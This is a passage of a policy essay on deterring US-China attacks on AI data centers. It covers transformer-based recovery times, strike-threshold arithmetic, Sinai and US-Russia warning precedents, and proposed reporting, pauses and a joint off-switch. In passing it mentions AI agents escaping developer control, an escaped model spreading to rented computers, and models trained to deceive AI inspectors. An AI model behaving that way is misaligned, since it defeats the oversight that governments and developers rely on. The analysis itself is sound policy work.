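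A company can build an entire data center in a year, even though one transformer takes more than two, partly because developers order equipment long before they need it. A company whose transformers have just burned won't have ordered replacements in advance.

Much of the wait for a new transformer is time spent in line. A few years ago, delivery took about six months, and a government could give a bombed data center the next transformer off the production line, though another customer would then wait longer. Patrick Tarver, a broker quoted by Power Magazine, says there is no real shortage and that he can deliver a standard substation transformer within 12 to 14 months of the approval of its drawings. He makes money by selling transformers, and the magazine found his claim difficult to check. Even if he is right, thousands of working chips could be without power for a year or more.

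The kind of crisis that would lead to an attack could also worsen the transformer shortage. Tuddenham reports a Johns Hopkins University forecast that the United States will be almost 15 percent short of transformers over the next four years if demand stays high. The gap would grow to about 25 percent if trade with unstable partners broke down. Large transformers need a special steel that only one American mill produces.

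### Two months or two years

Suppose drones destroy the transformers at an exposed data center but leave the chips mostly unharmed. The owner might have the site running again in two months if it has compatible transformers in storage, but might need two years if it has to order new ones. An exposed site can therefore recover quickly from this kind of damage if its owner keeps spares. Recovery would take longer if a fire destroyed the chips as well, however many spare transformers the owner had.

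The spare transformers would cost millions of dollars, compared with billions for the data center. But a transformer built for one site may not work at another. The Johns Hopkins researchers recommend more standardized designs, which would let several data centers share a small stock of spares.

Suppose also that the rival is nine months from finishing a dangerous model and the worried government, six months behind, is 15 months from finishing its own. The government attacks and hits its target. The table shows who would then be ahead.

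| What happens to the attacker's own site | Rival recovers in two months | Rival recovers in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Rival does not retaliate | Rival ahead by 4 months | Attacker ahead by 18 months |
| Attacker loses two months | Rival ahead by 6 months | Attacker ahead by 16 months |
| Attacker loses two years | Rival ahead by 28 months | Rival ahead by 6 months |

If both countries recover equally fast, an exchange of attacks delays them both and leaves the attacker's rival still six months ahead. The delay might satisfy a government that wanted time to negotiate or mainly feared a loss of control, but it would not help one that wanted to catch up.

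A strike that sets the rival back two years also makes the attacking government the new leader, if the rival doesn't retaliate. The rival then has the same reason to attack that the government had before, and 15 months in which to do it.

The strike model can include these delays. Suppose the loss from the rival's success is 100 if it is six months ahead, and proportionally less if its lead is shorter. An attack works 80 percent of the time and, as before, brings total losses of 12 to an attacking government whose own sites are exposed and slow to repair. If the rival needs two years to recover, attacking looks worthwhile once the chance of a dangerous breakthrough passes 15 percent. If the rival needs only two months, a successful attack prevents just a third of the loss, and the threshold rises to 45 percent.

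The stored transformers would therefore discourage an attack about as much as hardening both countries' sites did earlier. But if the government can also repair its own sites in two months, and loses 5 instead of 20 from a reply, its threshold drops to 17 percent, almost as low as when both sides were slow to recover.

### Problems with quick recovery

The threshold drops because quick repairs make the data center a less valuable hostage. Its owner will behave well to avoid losing it for two years, but may accept the risk of losing it for two months. The data center keeps some value as a hostage because the owner would still have to pay for destroyed chips. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Inner Mongolia site at $6.4 billion. But an attack that only cut off the power would do far less lasting harm.

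Quick recovery also undermines the reason for exposing the site, because a country would hardly give up a dangerous project to avoid a two-month delay. But even the six-month delay in Delaney's forecast would erase the entire lead in the example, so a strike that caused it would be just as tempting as one that caused a two-year delay. It is hard to find a recovery time that is long enough to restrain the owner but too short to tempt its rival to strike.

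An attacker that can't set its rival back two years with one strike could try to do it with several. If each strike set the rival back two months, it would take 12. An attacker that lost the full 12 each time would lose 144 in total, more than the loss the strikes were meant to prevent. One that could also recover quickly would lose only 4.5 each time, or 54 in total, which might seem acceptable if a breakthrough were likely. Ukraine could keep hitting Yandex without deciding each time whether to begin a war, but the United States and China would have to make that decision at the first attack, and might not be able to stop at the second.

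Repeated sabotage becomes harder to hide, even though it looks cheaper. If each covert attack has an independent 10 percent chance of being traced, the chance of tracing at least one of 12 is 72 percent. An owner that can keep working after the first few incidents has more time to collect evidence, which makes its threat of punishment more believable even when no single attack is easy to attribute.

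More worryingly, the attacker may target the means of recovery. If spare transformers shorten the delay, they become worth bombing along with the data center, as do the factories that make them and the mill that supplies their steel. Hitting the mill would slow repairs throughout the American power grid, harming people who have nothing to do with AI, and the United States would probably treat it as an attack on the whole country. Keeping spares in several places, including some abroad, would make such attacks less tempting. Mueller advises governments to find weaknesses like the reliance on one mill before an enemy does.

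### The side that can rebuild

Quick recovery is much more dangerous when only one country has it. In the example, a country that could recover in two months would be willing to attack a slow rival once the chance of a breakthrough reached 6 percent, while the slow country would hold back until it reached 45 percent. An agreement that exposed both countries' data centers equally would therefore restrain the slower one far more.

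The United States would probably replace its chips much faster than China could. Modern AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it available as Huawei in 2026. The gap should shrink to 11 times by 2028, but by then Nvidia will get about nine times as much computing from each gigabyte as Huawei. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia roughly 100 times Huawei's computing output in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly found that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half as much as Nvidia.

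China can also use foreign chips, which Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring for at least the next few years. The Council estimated that if the United States allowed the export of 3 million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, they would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But after an American attack, Washington would decide whether China could legally buy replacements, which would give it control over much of China's recovery. By refusing sales, it could extend a two-month delay to two years without attacking again.

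The American advantage is less secure than it appears from these figures. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design, and a war over AI could easily cut off that supply. China would also have fewer machines to replace, since the United States would lose about 14 times as much computing power as China if both the Inner Mongolia site and Colossus 2 were destroyed. Waiting for transformers could also delay the reopening of an American data center long after the new chips had arrived.

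Mueller points out another inequality. The American AI industry is so large, and private companies hold so many duplicate parts of it, that Washington would struggle to make it vulnerable enough to reassure anyone. Washington could agree to leave its data centers exposed and still move important work to commercial sites after an attack. China has fewer spare chips, so it would give up more under the same agreement. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask for limits on spare computing capacity as well as on bunkers, but the American capacity they would want to limit also runs ordinary businesses.

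## Shared warning, from the Sinai stations to US-China talks on AI

In 1975 Israel agreed to give up two defensible mountain passes, and in return it got a system that would warn it of an Egyptian attack. Under agreed exposure, countries with AI data centers would similarly go without fortifications, so they would need some other reason to feel safe. In the strike model, good warning discouraged an early attack more than hardening did, but only if it arrived in time and the government believed it.

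### Two passes in the Sinai

After the October 1973 war, Israel still held the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main route for a large armored force across the Sinai desert. According to *Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni 1998), Israel's defense minister, Shimon Peres, said the country needed twelve hours' warning and that the withdrawal under discussion in early 1975 would leave it only six.

The *Interim Agreement between Israel and Egypt* (1975) created a buffer zone around the Sinai passes. Each country ran one surveillance station there, with up to 250 staff, to watch the other's forces from a distance. The United States ran three watch stations at the passes, staffed by no more than 200 civilians. Congress would not let serving soldiers or intelligence officers operate the American system, so a few State Department officials ran it with technicians from E-Systems, a Texas electronics company.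 The system was working 28 days after construction began.

The Americans used sensors to detect movement and people to decide what it meant. They placed 200 to 300 sensors near the roads. Most picked up vibrations in the ground, and others responded to sound, metal or weight. When one went off, two people in the nearest watch station looked for the cause with binoculars, a telescope or a night-vision device. If they saw something forbidden, they radioed the base camp, where a State Department official sent the same message to Israel, Egypt and the United Nations force at the same time. The message could reach them within five minutes.

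The sensors went off about 200 times a day. Supply trucks, UN patrols, low-flying aircraft and grazing camels all triggered them. Over almost four years there were nearly 290,000 alarms, but the Americans reported only 90 violations, fewer than one for every 3,000 alarms. They attributed 67 to Israel and two to Egypt, and the rest involved aircraft or people they could not identify. Israel's total was higher partly because some sensors were right beside its zone and none were close to Egypt's. A joint Egyptian-Israeli commission met monthly, or sooner if either country asked, and settled every case.

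### Why both sides believed the reports

Egypt and Israel trusted the Americans partly because neither country got better information from them than the other. The mission tried to treat both countries alike in everything, including where it bought supplies and where its staff went on leave. Former operators told Vannoni that both sides tested the system to see how well it worked and whether it was fair.

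The sensors were simple and unclassified, several types had already been used in Vietnam, and they sent their signals without encryption. Vannoni thinks a more advanced system would have been harder to accept, because each side would have suspected it of gathering intelligence.

The Americans also inspected the Egyptian and Israeli surveillance stations about once a month, and an official stood at each gate day and night. Inspectors could go anywhere inside, but only to check for forbidden military equipment. They had no authority to find out what the surveillance devices could do. At the start they found several weapons at the Israeli station, which were gone three days later. Inspectors at a data center would likewise have to confirm one fact without learning the owner's secrets, but a dangerous training run is much harder to recognize than a gun.

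Neither Egypt nor Israel could send the Americans home on its own. The United States promised to leave only if its staff were in danger, if they were no longer needed, or if both countries asked. This mattered because Egypt had ordered an earlier UN force out of the Sinai in May 1967, which helped bring on the Six-Day War.

It is harder to say how much the stations contributed to peace. Nobody tried to send an army through the passes, so the system never had to detect a real attack. It did prevent some misunderstandings. Israeli target practice and Egyptian construction blasting each made the other side fear that fighting had resumed, until the Americans explained the noise. Ensio Siilasvuo, the Finnish general who oversaw the UN force, thought the stations added very little security. The congressional audit office, GAO, found in *An Evaluation of the U.S. Early Warning System in the Sinai*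 (1977) that the mission had met its terms, but in a passage that Vannoni quotes, it ranked the surveillance below the simple presence of Americans.

Siilasvuo had his own force's reputation to defend, and Vannoni wrote for a laboratory center devoted to this kind of monitoring. But even Siilasvuo thought that having Americans in the middle of the Sinai strongly discouraged either side from attacking.

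The United States and China would struggle to find anyone to play this role. Egypt and Israel both wanted American support, and Washington gave Israel assurances about oil and paid $13 million for Egypt's surveillance station. No country has that kind of influence over both Washington and Beijing, so the two would probably have to staff a warning system together.

### A joint center that never opened

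The United States and Russia once planned a warning center with a joint staff. In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights, and Russia put its nuclear forces on high alert for about eight minutes. In 1998, the two countries' presidents agreed to share information from their missile warning systems.

The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow under two directors with equal authority. Each country would report the launches that its own satellites and radars detected, in near real time if possible. Each report would give the launch time, the general type of missile, its direction, and roughly where and when it would land. Since both countries would report the same launches, an officer who saw something odd could check it against the other country's data. Neither side had to reveal which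 sensor a report came from.

According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the two countries had already successfully run a temporary version of the joint center around New Year 2000, when they feared that computers might mishandle the change of date.

The permanent center was due to open a year after the signing, but it never did. The memorandum left taxes, customs duties and liability for damage to be settled later, and barred construction until the two governments agreed on liability. They argued about these matters for years. By 2007 the United States was planning to put missile interceptors in Poland. Two Russian officials then said that if Washington went ahead, Moscow would not want to risk revealing sensitive details of its warning systems, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*.

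The Sinai agreement had settled the same legal problems in one sentence, which exempted the American staff from local taxes, customs and lawsuits. The stations also had to be ready by February 1976, when Israeli troops were due to finish leaving the passes. The Moscow center had no such deadline, so each government could let a tax dispute drag on without feeling any less safe.

### Notices that still get through

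A less ambitious arrangement has lasted much longer. Since 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have each run a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The centers exchange written notices around the clock, but they don't inspect anything or judge whether a notice is true. In 2013 the two countries extended the link to cover cyber incidents.

They seem to have survived the collapse of most nuclear arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). A month later, after an American missile test, Russia's deputy foreign minister said a 1988 agreement to announce such launches was still working, as B92's *Moscow admits* (2026) reports. He did not mention the centers, but these notices usually go through them.

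One reason may be that they never depended on a treaty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* points out that neither the centers nor the presidential hotline came from one. A launch notice also helps the country that sends it, because a rival is less likely to mistake a test for an attack. Each side therefore has a selfish reason to keep sending notices even when relations are terrible.

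The same reasoning would apply to many training runs. A company about to fill a huge data center with harmless work would probably like its government to tell China so. But a government planning a capability dash has strong reason to say nothing, or to describe it as something else. Notices could therefore clear up many false alarms and still not reveal the project that a rival fears most.

### Washington and Beijing open a channel

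American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. The two sides then discussed AI during trade consultations in September, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive.

Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American one uses the term "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese one uses AI. The American wording therefore doesn't show that the two governments have agreed to discuss superintelligence in the sense MAIM's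 supporters mean. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That may matter just as much, because an attack on a data center would be a military crisis.

The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On November 11, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the two countries had launched it, but six days later the November talks were still to come. Bessent said either country should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models. But nobody had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China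 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December, there was apparently still no public report that the meeting had taken place.

So after seven months the two governments had announced a dialogue and promised a hotline, but not publicly agreed on any rules for using it. That isn't especially slow, since the American and Russian presidents took almost two years to turn their 1998 promise into a signed memorandum. The kind of alert Bessent described would be useful if AI agents escaped their developer's control and attacked computers abroad. A prompt message from Beijing could have helped the players in RAND's exercise, who had to respond to such an attack without knowing who was behind it. But neither government would learn from an incident channel that the other had started a dangerous training run.

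### What each side would report

Besides a hotline, Hendrycks and colleagues want transparency into data centers, which they list among the measures that would keep MAIM stable. Nobody has published agreed rules for this, but the older arrangements suggest what such rules might include. The times in the table are illustrative.

| What the owner reports | When | How the rival could check |
|---|---|---|
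| A training run on more than 100,000 chips | 30 days before it starts | Electricity use and chip counts |
| The number of chips in use at each large site | Every week | Meters that both sides have tested |
| AI systems doing AI research without human review | Before it starts | Inspectors reading records on site |
| An escaped model or stolen weights | Within an hour | Questions over the hotline |

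The third event matters most to MAIM's supporters and is the hardest to define. A company may hand its research to AI gradually, as MIRI has argued, and a person could satisfy a rule requiring human review by approving every experiment without reading it. The two sides could instead report a measurable quantity, such as the share of a laboratory's computing used for experiments that AI systems designed. Even if the measure is imperfect, a rise from 20 percent to 70 percent in a month would be good reason to ask questions.

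Both countries would need to see the same readings at the same time. A joint center could collect them, with an American and a Chinese officer on every shift. Each officer would also need a direct line to someone who could reach the president or the general secretary. Norway told Russia about its 1995 rocket launch weeks in advance, but the message did not reach the radar crews.

Supporters of the plan also suggest AI inspectors. An AI system could read a laboratory's code and commands on site and report only whether the work followed the rules, so no foreign engineer would have to see the code. If this worked, it would help protect trade secrets, which a human inspector cannot forget. Egypt and Israel trusted their sensors because anyone could understand them, but nobody can yet be that sure of an AI system. China might suspect an American AI inspector of copying secrets, and either side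 might train its own models to deceive the inspector. Electricity meters and chip counts would reveal less but are a better place to start.

### From an alarm to a pause

In the Sinai, an Egyptian armored force would still have needed hours to cross the desert to Israel's lines after setting off the first sensor, so Israel could wait for an observer with a telescope to check the alarm. A rival would not have that time with a finished AI model, because its owner can copy it in under an hour. An AI agreement would have to create the delay by other means.

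The two sides could create it with a pause. Suppose either side could ask a few times a year for a ten-day halt to a training run that worried it, and the run had to stop while inspectors visited. The owner would lose ten days per halt, whereas in the earlier example, bombing the site on day 92 delayed the model by 392 days if no copy had left the building.

The owner might secretly continue training from a saved copy. Inspectors could never find every copy, but they could watch the few other sites large enough to continue it at a useful speed. If the owner moved the run to a site a quarter as fast, it would gain only two and a half days' worth of progress at the original speed during the pause.

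The pause would have to start quickly. In the example with weekly copies, a government that wanted to delay its rival by six months had to attack by day 42. If an alarm comes on day 20, the inspectors arrive within three days, and the run stays paused for ten, the government has its answer around day 30. The rules for the Moscow center allowed up to 30 days to convene the joint commission and another 30 before a deadlock went to the two governments. Under those rules, the answer might not come until day 80.

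A joint off-switch, with a key held by each country, would enforce the pause. If stopping the machines required both keys, an owner determined to continue could refuse to turn its own. If one key were enough, a country that was behind could keep stopping the leader's work without losing anything itself, so the agreement would have to limit how often it could do so. The agreement could also require the country that turned the key to pause a run of its own, though this would matter little to a country with nothing important under way. The switch would be an obvious target for hackers, and an owner could rewire the building in a crisis. But rewiring would take time, and if monitors noticed it, they would have a clearer warning than a model's test scores could give.

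Even with these measures, either government would be able to attack. The two sides could promise not to use force during a pause, and a government that broke the promise would find it hard to claim it had no alternative.

### How the warning could fail

False alarms are tolerable if someone can check them before anyone acts. In the earlier example with frequent false alarms, a government attacked 58 percent of the time, mostly by mistake. Suppose inspectors check each alarm, correctly identifying 90 percent of the dangerous runs and wrongly flagging 10 percent of the harmless ones. The government then attacks only 20 percent of the time, and four-fifths of those attacks target a real danger. An inspection that finds nothing lowers the estimated chance of a breakthrough from 31 percent to about 5 percent, well below the threshold for attacking even an exposed site.

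Deliberate silence is harder to deal with. In the Sinai, Americans did the reporting, so an Egyptian general could not hide his tanks by failing to report them. A system that relies on notices from the owner also needs independent evidence. If satellites showed a declared site running at full power and no notice had arrived, the silence would be a violation, and a much clearer one than a gradual improvement in a model. At an undeclared site, a missing notice would not alert the rival, who would not know there was anything to report.

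A government might stay silent only because it did not yet know of a problem. Private companies train the leading American models, and an engineer may notice something alarming weeks before anyone in government hears of it. Washington would need a law requiring companies to report to the government before it could promise to tell Beijing anything within an hour.

A government may also receive a truthful warning after it has made up its mind. Iran disclosed its new enrichment plant at Isfahan only a day before Israel attacked in 2025, and by then an inspection was very unlikely to change Israel's plans. Weekly readings would help more than dramatic alerts, because officials who had watched a site for a year would know what was normal there and have less to learn in the last few days.

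The information could also help an attacker. Under agreed exposure, the rival already knows where the buildings are, but if it is also told a run's starting date and expected length, it can estimate when the run will end, which is when the pressure to strike may be greatest. The Moscow memorandum limited this kind of risk by calling for a missile's general type and the area of the launch, but not the sensor that detected it. An AI notice could similarly give the size and purpose of a run but omit the layout of the power supply and where the owner keeps copies. The finishing date is much harder to conceal, because anyone who knows the number of chips and the planned amount of computing can estimate it.

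Inspectors would see much more than the notices contained, but a host government could expel them at any time, because American and Chinese data centers stand on home soil, while the Sinai stations stood in a buffer zone that neither army controlled. Losing the inspectors would cut off much of what the rival could see, as it did in Iran. Expelling them in the middle of a run would also warn the rival that something had changed. Siilasvuo made a similar point about peacekeepers, whom an attacker must either order aside, which alerts the victim, or drive through in front of the whole world.

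### When both sides want the run to stop

A joint response could most easily replace an attack if both governments feared the same thing. If an American laboratory lost control of a model and copies of it started running on rented computers in several countries, Washington would want to stop them as much as Beijing would. Bombing the laboratory would achieve little by then, but the two governments could search their own networks, shut down the rented machines and tell each other what they found. Bessent's hotline would suit this case well.

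Joint action could also make an attack unnecessary if the suspicion was wrong. If an owner could show that a training run that alarmed its rival was only producing an ordinary commercial model, the rival would have no reason to attack. The Sinai stations mostly provided this kind of reassurance, which may be the most valuable service a joint center could perform.

The hardest case is a run that might give its owner a decisive advantage, when the owner knows this and wants to continue. Inspectors would then confirm the rival's fear. On day 30 both governments would agree about the facts, but the rival would still have twelve days in which an attack could gain it six months. A pause would only postpone the decision, and the rival might use it to prepare its bombers while the owner sent more copies to other cities.

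Postponement can still be worthwhile if the two sides can reach a settlement. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in March 1979, three years after the stations opened, and Vannoni writes that the confidence created by monitoring was a major contributor. But the two countries also had something to trade, since Israel could return the rest of the Sinai and Egypt could recognize Israel. Washington and Beijing might offer each other access to the finished model, or agree that neither would automate AI research before a certain date. They would have to work out most of the bargain before the alarm, because ten days would not be enough to negotiate it from scratch.
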